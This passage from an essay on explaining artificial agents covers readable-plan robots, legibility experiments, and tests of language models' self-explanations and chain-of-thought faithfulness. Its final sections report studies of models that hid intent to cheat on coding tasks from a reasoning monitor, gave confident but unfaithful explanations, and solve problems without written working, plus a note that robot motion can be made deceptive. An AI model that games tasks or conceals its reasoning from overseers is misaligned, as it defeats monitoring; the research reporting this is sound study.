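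Another defence is that one model can unify many phenomena. Pairs of people who swing their legs while watching each other show the same switch as the fingers, and researchers have described both with the same kind of equation. Gervais objects that a description doesn't explain one system just because it also fits another. The objection is fair if we want to know how a particular person's fingers work, but a list of the nerves in one person's arms won't help us understand why fingers and pairs of people behave alike, because two people have no nerves in common. Ross (2014) defends this sort of explanation in *Dynamical Models and Explanation in Neuroscience*, arguing that some models in neuroscience explain without meeting Kaplan and Craver's requirement. She compares them to what the philosopher Robert Batterman calls minimal models, which leave out details that make no difference to the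 behaviour.

Gervais prefers a different defence, that a dynamical model can provide understanding. By this he means that scientists can see roughly what follows from it without exact calculation. His example is a model of how one rhythm can run ahead of another that drives it. In its simplest form, the leader *x* and the follower *y* obey

d*x*/d*t* = *f*(*x*)
d*y*/d*t* = *f*(*y*) + *k*(*x*(*t*) − *y*(*t* − *τ*))

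The follower corrects itself by comparing the leader's present state with its own state a time *τ* ago. When the two are equal, the correction is zero and the follower is already where the leader will be after a time *τ*. With suitable values of *k* and *τ*, the follower can stay ahead without calculating a forecast. Researchers have used this model to suggest how body temperature and hormone levels anticipate the cycle of day and night. Under the same equations, one leader could drive many followers, each with its own delay.

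Kaplan and William Bechtel reply that, until someone identifies the parts that do this in a real animal, the model shows only how a body clock might work. They seem to be right. A false theory can be as easy to understand as a true one, so understanding a model doesn't show that it gives the actual cause.

A dynamical model can also meet the mechanists' requirement directly. Gervais argues that researchers can upgrade such a model by saying which parts its variables stand for. Kaplan, in *Moving parts*, likewise treats dynamics as a way to describe how a mechanism's activities unfold over time. Carlos Zednik reads Beer's analysis as mechanistic because it identifies the agent's parts and shows how they work together. Nir Fresco agrees but says the analysis is therefore no longer purely dynamical. He and Zednik disagree mostly about words.

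Beer could match his variables to parts because he could inspect the network. Someone who has only films of an agent usually can't do this, so by Kaplan and Craver's standard she may be able to predict what it does but not explain it.

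## Agents built with readable plans and goals

Beer's agent was hard to explain partly because nobody had arranged its network for people to understand. A builder can make an agent easier to explain through explicit cognitive design, which means storing its goals, beliefs or plans in a form that people can read and making the agent act on them. Readable goals aren't enough by themselves. For example, a label reading "looking for people" on a robot wouldn't help an observer explain the robot's behavior if its program worked the same way without the label.

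### Beliefs, desires and intentions

A belief-desire-intention agent keeps three lists. Its beliefs are facts about its surroundings, its desires are goals, and its intentions are plans it has committed to. In *Taking the Intentional Stance Seriously, or “Intending” to Improve Cognitive Systems*, Bridewell traces the idea to the philosopher Michael Bratman, who argued in the 1980s that intentions store the results of earlier decisions. A person who has decided to walk to the bakery doesn't have to decide again at every corner, and she can plan tomorrow's sandwiches assuming she will have bread.

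Suppose engineers build the warehouse robot this way. It is carrying a parcel to the loading dock when its battery falls to 18%. Its program then goes through a cycle:

1. It updates its beliefs. The battery is at 18%, the charger is free, a spare battery is within reach, and the arm is holding a parcel.
2. It checks its goals. One is to keep the battery above 20%, so it needs a plan for that.
3. It looks through a library of plans that the engineers wrote, in order of preference. The first is to fit a spare battery, which requires a spare within reach and an empty arm. The second is to drive to the charger, which requires the charger to be free.
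4. The arm is full, so only the second plan qualifies. The robot adopts it as an intention and suspends the delivery.
5. It moves towards the charger and starts the cycle again. It keeps the intention until the battery is full or the charger is no longer free.

An observer can tell from the lists that the robot is going to the charger because its battery is below 20% and the charger is free, and that it isn't fitting the spare because its arm is full. She can also predict that the robot would have fitted the spare if it had put the parcel down first, even though nobody has seen it do so. The list of goals shows that the robot is responding to its battery and not to a timer, which no table of its past behaviour could establish.

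The familiar words can mislead the observer, however. If she reads "intention: recharge" and fills in the rest from her experience of people, she is guessing again. Bridewell points out that "intention" means much less in these programs than in ordinary life. If someone's usual road home is closed, we expect her to find another. Knowing her plans also helps us predict which objects and events will matter to her, but a program's list named "intentions" may not help us predict this. If a pallet blocks the way to the charger, the robot will look for another route only if the engineers gave it a way to do so.

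### Rules and preferences in Soar

A cognitive architecture is a general framework for memory, decisions and learning, to which programmers add knowledge about a particular task. One of the oldest is Soar, which John Laird, Allen Newell and Paul Rosenbloom began developing in the early 1980s. Soar keeps a description of the current situation in working memory, and much of its knowledge consists of if-then rules. Some rules propose operators, which are things Soar could do next, and other rules compare these proposals.

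In the warehouse, one rule would propose delivering the parcel and another would propose charging. If the battery is below 20%, a third rule would rank charging higher, so Soar would select charging. The explanation consists of the two proposals and the rule that ranked them.

If no rule ranks the proposals, Soar reaches an impasse and creates a subgoal to resolve it. It might work out that delivering the parcel first would use 5% of the battery and leave 13%, which is enough to reach the charger. It would then choose to deliver, and could store the result as a new rule to decide immediately next time. An observer therefore has to read the agent's current rules, which may differ from the ones its programmers wrote.

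### Explainable agency

Langley, Meadows and colleagues, in *Explainable Agency for Intelligent Autonomous Systems*, use the term explainable agency for an agent's ability to explain its decisions and the reasoning that produced them. One of their examples is a self-driving car that takes an unfamiliar turn, whose passenger may want to know why. They ask that such an agent be able to:

- explain the choices it made while planning, including the alternatives it considered
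- report what it did, in more or less detail
- explain how events departed from its plan and how it adapted
- put all this in terms that people use, such as beliefs and goals

Readable lists satisfy only part of this. By evening the warehouse robot's battery is full and its beliefs have changed, so the lists no longer contain the reason for the morning's trip. The robot also needs a record of what it believed at the time and which plans it ruled out, and a way to find the right entry. How it presents the answer, in words or on a screen, is a separate choice.

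### The R5 experiments

Wortham, Theodorou and Bryson (2017), in *Improving Robot Transparency*, tested whether a readable plan helps untrained people. Their robot, R5, is a small tracked machine that searches an area for people. It runs on a prioritised reactive plan, a list of drives that each have a priority and a condition that activates them. The robot follows the highest-priority drive whose condition holds, and switches if the condition for a higher-priority drive is met.

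| Drive, highest priority first | Condition | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|
| Sleep | it is near an obstacle and isn't checking for a person | shuts down for a fixed time to save power |
| Protect Motors | the motors draw too much current | stops, signals for help and waits |
| Moving So Look | it is moving without scanning ahead | scans for obstacles |
| Detect Human | an obstacle ahead is close, a sensor detects heat, and the robot has moved far enough from the last person it found | moves about and flashes coloured lights |
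| Emergency Avoid | the corner sensors detect something close | reverses and turns to the clearer side |
| Roam | it isn't sleeping | explores and steers around obstacles |

Suppose R5 is roaming and comes up to someone sitting on the floor. It detects heat and a close obstacle, and it last found somebody on the other side of the room. Those three conditions release Detect Human, which outranks Roam, so the robot stops exploring and flashes its lights. The lights are meant to make the person move, because movement keeps triggering the heat sensor and so confirms that someone is there. An onlooker who didn't know this might take the flashing for a greeting.

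Unlike the other drives, sleep has a priority that starts low and rises steadily until the robot has slept. R5 may therefore turn away from a wall and then shut down beside it ten minutes later. A reader of the plan can see that the difference comes from how long ago R5 last slept.

In the first experiment, 45 people watched a five-minute video of R5 in a pen with a researcher and various objects. For 23 of them, the video also had a diagram of the drives, which lit up each drive as it became active. The viewers then described in their own words what the robot was doing, why its lights flashed and what the researcher was doing. A marker who didn't know which video each viewer had seen gave each answer up to two points. For the second experiment, Wortham and colleagues took R5 to a science centre in Bristol, where 55 adults watched it in person. A large screen showed the plan live for 27 of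 them and was off for the other 28.

| | Online, no display | Online, with display | In person, no display | In person, with display |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, out of 6 | 1.86 | 3.39 | 1.89 | 3.52 |
| Said the robot was thinking | 36% | 65% | 46% | 56% |
| Said they understood its objective | 68% | 74% | 50% | 89% |
| Rating of its intelligence, out of 5 | 2.64 | 2.74 | 2.96 | 3.15 |

The display raised accuracy by about a point and a half in both experiments, and neither result is likely to be due to chance (*p* = 0.0065 online and 0.0013 in person). The two sets of scores may not be on quite the same scale, because the in-person scores also count a fourth question, about why the robot sometimes stopped. Wortham and colleagues still give the maximum as 6.

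The researchers had expected people who could see the robot's mechanism to use fewer mental terms for the robot. Online, people who could see the mechanism were more likely to say that the robot was thinking than those who could not, though this result was borderline (*p* = 0.05). Among people who took part in person, the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

Some viewers made wild guesses even with the display. One with a science or engineering background thought R5 might be making a 3D map of the room, and another thought it was aiming for a black spot in a picture. Braitenberg claimed that people overestimate a mechanism's complexity, and these guesses are better evidence for that than the classroom reactions to SAM.

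The screen showed the drives' names, so a viewer could learn that R5 looks for people by reading the words "Detect Human". That is a benefit of a readable plan. But nobody in either experiment was asked to predict what the robot would do next, so we don't know how much the display would have helped with that.

### Feeling that one understands

In Bristol, the display greatly increased the share of visitors who said they understood R5's objective, yet their answers earned little more than half marks. In *Dynamics of Mental Models*, Gebellí, Garell and colleagues (2025) tracked both claimed and actual understanding for five weeks in a rehabilitation unit for mostly elderly patients. Their robot patrolled the rooms and sent an alert if it found someone on the floor, a patient standing alone or a closed door that should have been open. The 31 nurses and nursing assistants repeatedly answered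 six multiple-choice questions about how the robot worked and rated their confidence in each answer.

An introductory tutorial raised accuracy from 13% to 42% on questions about the topics it covered, and confidence from 0.14 to 0.53 on a scale from 0 to 1. On the other questions, confidence rose from 0.16 to 0.41, but accuracy rose only from 24% to 30%, which could be chance. One of these other questions was how the robot recognises a closed door. The robot concludes that a door is closed when it can't find a path into the room.

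The gap continued to grow as people used the robot. People who had spent more hours logged in to its app were surer about features they had no way to learn about (a correlation of 0.30) and less accurate (−0.40). These correlations are less reliable than they look, because the analysis treated 67 questionnaires as independent although they came from at most 31 people. Gebellí and colleagues think staff kept their wrong guesses because nothing the robot did corrected them.

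Many studies measure transparency only by asking people about it. *Measuring Transparency in Intelligent Robots* (Angelopoulos, Lacroix and colleagues, 2024) developed a questionnaire with 1,223 participants, who rated how explainable, legible and predictable a robot seemed. A robot could score well even if its users were wrong about how it works.

### Movements that reveal a goal

A builder can also help observers by making an agent move in ways they can interpret, without showing them anything inside it. In *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013) distinguish predictable motion from legible motion. A motion is predictable if an observer who knows the robot's goal would expect it. It is legible if someone watching can quickly work out the goal from the motion. Their experiments confirmed that the two properties can conflict.

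Suppose a robot is about to drive to one of two bins. Both are four metres ahead, one of them a metre to the left and the other a metre to the right. An observer thinks the bins equally likely, and considers a route ten times less likely for every metre it adds to the shortest one. Since the bins are equally far from the start, the odds in favour of the right-hand bin at any moment are

10^(distance left to the left bin − distance left to the right bin)

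If the robot heads straight for the right-hand bin, then halfway there it is 2.06 metres from that bin and 2.50 metres from the other. The odds that it is going to the right-hand bin are then about 2.7 to 1, or 73%. If it swings out to a point two metres ahead and 1.5 metres to the right, the distances are 2.06 and 3.20 metres, and the odds are about 14 to 1, or 93%. The detour makes the goal clearer sooner, but it adds 44 centimetres to a trip of 4.12 metres. An observer who already knew the goal would consider the detour 2.7 times less likely than the straight route.

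In *Generating Legible Motion*, Dragan and Srinivasa (2013) tested exaggerated robot movements on novices. Moderate detours made the robot's goal easier to recognise, but larger ones confused people and made them less confident.

An agent can have legible movements without a readable design. A trained neural network could learn to swing wide, and an observer would recognise its goal without learning anything about how it chose that goal. R5 is the opposite case, because its plan is readable but people who saw only its movements often misunderstood them. Legible movement also depends on the builder's good faith. *Legible Robot Motion Planning* (Dragan, 2015) extends the same mathematics to deception, and a robot built to mislead could swing out to the right and then turn to the left-hand bin.

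### What readability costs

R5's six drives are enough for a robot with one job, but people had to write each drive, choose its condition and rank it against the others. They would have to do more of this work for a robot with more jobs, and that robot still couldn't use knowledge that nobody had written down.

Agents with hand-written rules may also perform worse than agents that learn. Scores in the cooperative card game Hanabi give some idea of how much worse. Players see their partner's cards but not their own, and give each other a limited number of hints so that they can build five piles in the right order. A perfect score is 25. *The Hanabi Challenge* (2019) reported that learning programs ranged from about as good as the best hand-written ones to much worse, but learning programs soon moved ahead. *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi* lists published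 scores for programs that play with a copy of themselves. The best rule-based program, SmartBot, averaged 23.0. A learned program called Other-Play averaged 24.1, and the best learned program averaged 24.6. The tests weren't identical, so small differences may not mean much.

Siu and colleagues then asked 29 people to play three games with SmartBot and three with Other-Play, without telling them which was which. The researchers expected Other-Play to do better, because its designers had trained it to cooperate with unfamiliar partners. The scores didn't differ significantly. This doesn't show that the two programs are equally good partners, because individual results varied widely. One person's total over three games, out of a possible 75, was 57 points higher with one program than with the other.

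The players' preferences were much clearer. They trusted SmartBot more, thought they understood it better and preferred playing with it. The more experienced players disliked Other-Play more than the novices did, and one complained that it threw away the information he gave it. Three people who had scored 24 in a game with Other-Play still strongly preferred SmartBot, including one who had scored 70 points in total with Other-Play and 35 with SmartBot. A larger study of 241 people, *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (2025), also found that a team's score was a relatively poor guide to whether people liked their AI partner.

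None of the 29 players saw SmartBot's rules, so its popularity must have come from its behaviour. Its rules follow conventions that are common among human players, while learned programs can develop private ones. Some versions of Other-Play, for example, use a hint about colour to tell the partner to discard her fifth card. The study is therefore better evidence that people like familiar behaviour than that they like readable rules, although writing the rules by hand is one way to get familiar behaviour. It also measured only how well people felt they understood their partners.

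Hanabi suits hand-written programs because it is a small game with fixed rules. Nobody has written a program by hand that can recognise objects in photographs or hold an open-ended conversation nearly as well as a trained network can, so an agent built without learned parts would lose most of its ability at such tasks.

People can understand every rule in an agent and still not foresee what the rules will do together. Suppose R5 drives into a narrow corner. Emergency Avoid makes it back away from the left wall and turn right, Roam takes it forward, and the right wall sets off Emergency Avoid again. The robot could go back and forth until Sleep takes over, although no drive contains an instruction to stay in the corner. Six conditions, each either met or unmet, allow up to 64 combinations, and thirty can allow more than a billion.

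Finally, the method requires a builder who is willing to make the agent's plan readable, so it doesn't help someone studying a rat or bidding against another firm's software. A builder could also publish a plan that the agent doesn't use. R5's display took its data directly from the program that chose the robot's actions, but a visitor who saw only the screen had to take this on trust. She could have tested the displayed plan by creating the conditions for a particular drive and checking whether the robot did what the plan implied.

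### Readable plans around language models

Many builders now use a language model to supply the knowledge that nobody could write by hand, and surround it with a plan or state that people can read. This helps an observer only to the extent that the readable part determines the agent's behaviour.

In some hybrid systems, the readable plan determines much of what the agent does. *SHRIMP* (Schroder, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) lets people instruct a pair of robot arms in ordinary language. The language model GPT-5.1 turns each request into a sequence of steps, choosing from nine types such as "grasp", "pour" and "pick and place". Users can inspect the steps, change their details and try them in a simulation before running them on the real arms. The finished plan fixes which movements the arms make, in what order and where they end.

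However, the plan doesn't show why the model chose those steps. Six of the 35 people who tried the system reported that similar requests led to different plans. Sometimes the model ordered the steps differently, which left an arm in a position from which it couldn't reach its next target. Users could read every step of such a plan and still not understand why it had failed.

Schroder and colleagues compared the full system with a version that hid the plan. The full system raised transparency ratings from 4.34 to 4.77 on a seven-point scale, but people were no more successful at the tasks. Showing only the main steps, with no way to edit them, made no clear difference to the transparency ratings. People also felt that the full system was more work than this simpler version.

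Another advantage of writing a plan in a fixed vocabulary is that a separate program can check it, which matters because a readable plan may not work. A plan is valid if each action is possible when the agent takes it and the final state satisfies the goal. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) applies this standard to agents built on language models, so an agent that reaches its goal through an illegal action still fails. The tests gave little evidence that prompting strategies or agent architectures make these systems competent planners.

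Other hybrids use the readable part only to influence the model. Subaharan (2026), in *Controlling Long-Horizon Behavior in Language Model Agents with Explicit State Dynamics*, gave a language model a numerical mood, which a program updates after every turn of a conversation and inserts into the model's instructions. Write *a* for the mood, *u* for its rate of change, *m* for the mood that the latest exchange suggests, and *μ* for inertia. The update is

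new *u* = *μu* + (1 − *μ*)(*m* − *a*)
new *a* = *a* + new *u*

Suppose the mood starts at 0 and the conversation turns hostile, so that *m* is −1. After two turns the mood is −0.52 if *μ* is 0.8, but only about −0.15 if *μ* is 0.95. Anyone with the transcript can calculate the mood exactly, but the model's wording is still partly random.

In conversations that turned hostile and then friendly, the mood recovered in all five runs with *μ* at 0.8 and in none with *μ* at 0.95. These results describe the mood variable, whose inertia Subaharan built into the equation, so they are weak evidence about the replies. He saw differences in tone when he set the mood to different fixed values, but the main results don't measure how closely the wording followed the mood.

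Programming agents often have a plan in their instructions, and nothing forces them to follow it. Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026), in *From Plan to Action*, analysed 21,120 runs in which SWE-Agent tried to fix software bugs using four different language models. The standard plan has four phases: find the relevant code, write a test that reproduces the bug, patch the code, and validate the patch with tests. They scored each run's compliance as

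(coverage × order × fidelity)^(1/3)

Coverage is the share of the planned phases that occur, order is the share that occur in the right sequence, and fidelity falls if the agent adds other kinds of work. An agent that finds the code, patches it and stops would score 0.5 for coverage, 0.5 for order and 1 for fidelity. Its overall score would be 0.63, so an agent can score fairly high without testing anything.

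Compliance also doesn't show that the plan caused the behaviour. When Liu and colleagues removed the plan, two of the models, Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini, still followed much of it, presumably because they had learned the same routine in training. When the plan told Devstral-small to patch the code before reproducing the bug, the model usually reproduced the bug first anyway. An observer who saw these models only with the standard plan could easily have overestimated the plan's effect.

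The plan did have some effect, since all four models fixed fewer bugs without it and did better when the system repeated it every five steps. But no one could have predicted all of its effects by reading it. Adding a final step, in which the agent summarised its changes, made little difference to three of the models. With the fourth, DeepSeek-R1, the agent began issuing badly formed commands on 413 of the 497 bugs. These models are well behind the best models of late 2026, which may follow plans more reliably.

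Some agents write their own plans and revise them while working. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) scores such agents against their latest declared plan, so declaring a change does not lower their score. This is a reasonable way to judge whether an agent follows its plan, but an observer who relied on the first version would still have predicted wrongly.

Even if an agent followed its plan perfectly, the plan would leave much of its behaviour unspecified. Someone who reads the step "patch the code" can predict that the agent will edit the program before validating the patch, but not which lines it will change or whether the change will introduce a security flaw, because those depend on the language model.

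## Asking the agent to explain itself

An observer may not be able to tell whether the warehouse robot charges because its battery is low or because a timer has run out, however long she watches. If the robot can talk, she can ask it. Its answer would be a self-explanation, an agent's own verbal account of why it acted. Asking takes seconds and requires no access to the design.

Suppose the robot replies that it went to charge because its battery was low. This reply is more behaviour, and unlike a stored plan that has been shown to drive the robot's actions, it may come from a process unrelated to the one that steered the wheels. But she can test the explanation by giving the robot a fresh battery. If it still goes to charge, the explanation was wrong.

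### Why an agent may be wrong about itself

An agent may have information about itself that nobody else has. A person who leaves a party early may remember deciding to leave an hour before. A language model explains its answer using the same network that produced the answer, so the explanation could contain some information about what really caused it to give that answer.

The agent could also be guessing. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes shoppers who were asked which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings, laid out in a row, was the best quality. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, yet none of them gave its position as a reason. When the researchers asked whether position could have mattered, nearly all the shoppers said no.

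Psychologists call this confabulation, which means giving a false account while believing it. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often infer their own reasons the way an onlooker would, from common ideas about why anyone would make such a choice. These explanations can still be right, but only when the common ideas are right.

Language models learned to explain from text in which people justify their choices, so they can produce reasons that sound good. Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026) point out in *Self-CTRL* that training usually scores each answer separately. A model can therefore learn to give plausible descriptions of itself that don't predict what it does. An agent may also benefit from misleading the observer.

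### Testing an explanation by prediction

Researchers usually can't compare an explanation with the true cause, because they don't know the true cause. They can test whether the explanation helps someone predict the agent. This property is called counterfactual simulatability, and the test has five steps:

1. The agent answers a question and explains its answer. For example, it says that a patient probably doesn't have heart disease, because he is under 50.
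2. A researcher changes the question slightly, for instance by making the patient 65.
3. An observer sees the original question, the agent's answer and the changed question, and predicts the agent's new answer.
4. The observer predicts again after reading the explanation.
5. The agent answers the changed question, and the researcher checks both predictions.

The score, measured over many questions, is the observer's accuracy with explanations minus her accuracy without them. The subtraction is essential because she may already predict well from the agent's earlier choice alone.

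Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) ran this test on 18 language models in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. Five models served as observers, including four of the 18. The test used 7,000 pairs of yes-or-no questions on topics such as diabetes, income and whether an employee would quit. Most of the questions came from real records, and the two in each pair differed in at most two facts.

With GPT-5.2 as the agent, the observers were right 72.50% of the time without its explanations and 82.05% with them, a gain of 9.55 percentage points. Since an observer who starts at 72.50% can gain at most 27.50 points, Mayne and colleagues divide the gain by that maximum:

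(0.8205 − 0.7250)/(1 − 0.7250) = 0.0955/0.2750 ≈ 0.35

Out of 1,000 predictions, about 275 were wrong without the explanations and 180 with them, so the explanations removed about a third of the errors. A score of 1 would mean perfect prediction, and a negative score would mean the explanations made predictions worse. All 18 models scored between 0.11 and 0.37.

Between 5% and 15% of explanations, depending on the model, left all five observers with the wrong prediction. In one moral dilemma, a car could go straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight, citing the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve. Scores were lowest on moral dilemmas, averaging 0.06, and highest on diabetes, at 0.43.

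An explanation can also help an observer without revealing anything private about the agent. Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one by a model from a different family that had given the same answer. The GPT-5 models' own explanations scored 0.359 and the replacements 0.317. Models' own explanations scored higher in all five families, by 0.017 to 0.043, and Mayne and colleagues take this as evidence that models have some knowledge of themselves. That seems fair, but the replacements provided about nine-tenths of the benefit. The observers apparently learned mostly how a capable model might reason about the case.

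Some of the gain also came from correcting a bias in the observers, which too often predicted that a small change to a question would change the answer. When the answer stayed the same, one observer, Qwen3-32B, wrongly predicted a change 39% of the time without explanations and 20% of the time with them.

### Whether explanations help people

The observers in that study were all language models. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, also tested 28 people, all students. The participants saw GPT-4's answer to a yes-or-no general-knowledge question, such as whether a cheetah could outrun an ordinary car, and then predicted its answer to a similar question, such as whether a cheetah could outrun a sports car.

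Participants predicted correctly 63.4% of the time with explanations and 61.4% without them. With about 700 predictions in each condition, this difference could easily be chance. Their confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Hospital staff who worked with a patrol robot similarly became surer of how it worked without understanding it much better.

The participants' notes show that an explanation helped when it stated a rule that also covered the changed question, and misled them when they relied on a detail that turned out not to matter. One participant read an explanation that compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and wrongly concluded that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous.

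Language models seemed to gain far more from the same kinds of explanation, about 30 percentage points for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 15 for GPT-4.1. But the models could decline to answer, which Hong and Roth counted as wrong, while the people always had to choose. In one typical condition, GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy rose from 48% to 81%, mostly because it answered more questions. It attempted 57% of them without explanations and 91% with them, while its accuracy on the questions it attempted rose only from 84% to 88%.

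On the questions that people also answered, the language model's predictions matched theirs only about 60% of the time, compared with about 50% for random guessing. A study that uses only language models as observers is therefore weak evidence about whether an explanation would help a person.

### Lists of features and free explanations

An observer who can run the agent repeatedly can use feature attribution instead of relying on the agent's own account. She alters parts of the input, sees which changes affect the answer most, and lists those parts as an explanation.

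*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) later compared such lists with explanations that models wrote themselves. Three small models answered 1,204 questions about short passages, and GPT-5 mini predicted their answers to different questions about the same passages. The table gives the change in the percentage of answers that GPT-5 mini predicted exactly.

| What the observer saw | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
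|---|---|---|---|
| most influential sentence | +16.9 | +9.9 | +14.7 |
| influential sentence and words together | +8.9 | +8.1 | +8.8 |
| most influential word | −0.3 | −1.1 | +0.6 |
| list rewritten in fluent prose | +1.7 | +2.2 | +2.4 |
| model's own explanation, written after its answer | +3.2 | +2.8 | +4.5 |

A key sentence helped much more than the model's own explanation of its answer. A single word was useless, presumably because "1263" means little to an observer who doesn't know which event the model linked it to. Rewriting the list in fluent prose removed most of its value, so explanations that read well aren't necessarily more useful.

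This doesn't make lists better in general. Pointing to a sentence was a natural way to explain the answers because they were in the passage. It would be harder to explain a moral choice by quoting a sentence, since two agents could attend to the same sentence and draw opposite conclusions.

### Training agents to explain themselves

If ordinary training doesn't reward a model for describing itself accurately, perhaps extra training could. Pres and colleagues have a model describe its behaviour in one conversation and act in another. They reward the model when its description predicts what it does.

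They first tried this by training a model to produce sequences of heads and tails for 100 imaginary named coins, each with its own bias. They gave it the biases of only half the coins. For 40 of the others, they asked it for the bias and rewarded it according to how probable its own sequences would be if its answer were correct. Suppose it produces seven heads and three tails. That sequence has a probability of 0.7⁷ × 0.3³, or about 0.0022, if the bias is 70%, and 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.0010, if the coin is fair. The model therefore gets a higher reward for answering 70%.

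Pres and colleagues kept ten coins out of this training as a test. On those coins, the *R*² between the biases the model stated and the biases in its sequences rose from 0.24 to 0.64, where 1 is a perfect match. A model that had been told the biases of all 90 other coins did about as well, at 0.62.

They then asked Llama 3.1 8B to describe how it handled sensitive requests, such as requests for hate speech. Another model read these descriptions and wrote requests that Llama should refuse if the descriptions were accurate. Llama refused 36% of these requests before the training and 92% afterwards, and it still complied with 99% of the requests that it would accept according to its descriptions.

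Changing the behaviour to fit the descriptions worked less well for prediction. On a separate set of 400 requests, training the explanations raised the normalised score from −0.09 to 0.81, but training the behaviour lowered it to −0.29. Training the behaviour did make the model safer, cutting its failure rate on a test of harmful requests from 15% to 0.5%, but its descriptions stayed too vague for an observer to predict much from them.

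The method itself can produce vague descriptions. In early versions, the models' descriptions often ended up citing the principle "be safe", which is consistent with almost any behavior. Pres and colleagues had to require descriptions of what the model would refuse, what it would accept and under which conditions. The training data also has to include both refusals and acceptances. Qwen3-8B rarely refused anything, so its training did little to encourage precise descriptions of its limits.

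#### When trained explanations mislead

Rules about refusals are fairly simple, but the same approach had mixed results on behaviour that was harder to explain. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, looked for surprising responses in real conversations with language models. For each one, a second model edited the prompt and measured how often the behaviour recurred.

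In one case, a programmer had named a function's parameters "max" and "min", though they didn't work as a maximum and a minimum. Google's Gemma 3 27B misdescribed the range of numbers the function produced in 26 of 30 answers. When the investigator renamed the parameters "a" and "b", it did so in only 1 of 30, so the names had caused most of the errors.

Karvonen and colleagues trained two Qwen models on thousands of explanations from such investigations. They then tested whether the models' explanations of new cases helped observers predict which edits would change the models' behaviour. The explanations didn't help before training, but afterwards they helped weak observers and misled strong ones, because they were confident and specific but often wrong.

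The same explanations can help weak observers and hurt strong ones. Suppose the explanations point to the right answer 70% of the time and observers always follow them. An observer who would have been right 60% of the time without them improves to 70%, while one who would have been right 80% falls to 70%. Strong observers could avoid this loss only if they could tell which explanations to ignore.

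The smaller Qwen model also learned to report being influenced by things that hadn't affected its answers. Karvonen and colleagues asked it to judge people's conduct in personal disputes after a user had given an opinion. Before training, it cited the user's opinion in 1% of its explanations, whether or not the opinion had changed its answer. After training, it cited the opinion in 84% of the cases where the opinion had changed its answer and 82% of those where it hadn't. The larger model did better, citing the opinion in 61% and 31% of these cases, respectively.

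These results look very different from those of Mayne and colleagues, and Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the tasks may explain the difference. The earlier study used ordinary decisions based on a short list of facts, so an explanation that included the important facts often covered the change in the question. The later study selected odd behaviour and mistakes in long, messy conversations, where almost anything could be the cause and the model was least likely to identify it.

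The studies also used different observers. In Mayne and colleagues' study, the weakest observer gained 11.9 percentage points from explanations and the strongest gained 4.8. Karvonen and colleagues used observers as strong as Claude Opus 4.8, which had less to gain. But the strong observers in the earlier study still gained, so observer strength alone can't explain why explanations did harm in the later one.

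Training models to answer narrower questions worked better. Karvonen and colleagues trained each Qwen model to answer yes or no when asked whether a particular edit would change its behaviour. Both models became much more accurate, including on types of prompt they hadn't seen in training, and roughly matched Claude Opus 4.8.

They may simply have learned from past choices, as an outside observer would, without learning to look inside themselves. When Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B on the same records of one model's behaviour, the other model predicted that behaviour just as well as the model itself did. Mayne and colleagues found a small advantage for self-explanations in a different test, so the two results don't directly conflict, but how much models know about themselves remains uncertain.

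If the observer can run the edited prompt, she doesn't need to ask the agent what would happen. A full investigation of one behaviour cost only $1 to $2. Self-explanations would be most valuable where no such experiment is possible, but without the experiment nobody can check them.

### Reasoning written before the answer

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. The model reads this text while producing the answer, so the text may be part of what causes the answer, which a later explanation can't be. If a problem is too hard for the model to solve without writing down intermediate steps, some of the work has to appear in the chain of thought.

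In Hong and Roth's study of questions about passages, written reasoning was the most useful kind of explanation. It improved exact predictions by 18 to 24 percentage points, compared with 3 to 4.5 for explanations written after the answer. Much of this benefit wasn't specific to the model that wrote the reasoning. Llama's reasoning improved predictions of Llama by 24.0 points and predictions of the other two models by 18.2 on average. Some reasoning also came close to stating the answer. One example included the fact that the passage didn't mention the Office of Eastern Medicine, and the changed question asked when that office was founded. In their study of general knowledge, reasoning and explanations written after the answer improved language models' predictions by about the same amount.

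Written reasoning can leave out the real cause of a choice. Karvonen and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B a list of 14 television shows and asked it to choose two for a story. It always chose *Phineas and Ferb* and wrote in its reasoning that the show had been a big hit. But the show was first on the list, and when the investigator moved it to the end, the model chose it in only 4 of 30 attempts. Like the shoppers with the stockings, the model gave a sensible reason for a choice that depended mostly on position.

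In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) try to make models' reasoning more informative by rewarding reasoning that helps an observer predict the model's answers to changed questions. According to Karvonen and colleagues, the method produced a gain of 35 percentage points on questions with a planted hint, but only 2 points on more general questions. A model can learn to mention a familiar type of hint without learning to report whatever influenced its answer.

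Training can also make reasoning less informative. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring reasoning models for misbehavior*, penalised a model when its written reasoning showed that it meant to cheat on programming tasks. With enough of this training, the model learned to hide its intent and kept cheating, so its reasoning suggested more improvement than there was. Baker and colleagues therefore recommend against applying strong pressure of this kind to models' written reasoning.

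Models are also becoming less dependent on writing down their reasoning, according to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Ifeng) gives some of the figures in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). Without writing any working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with a limit of about 6 minutes for earlier models. The absence of written working therefore no longer shows that a model did little reasoning, and when a model does write out steps, they may not be the ones it needed.

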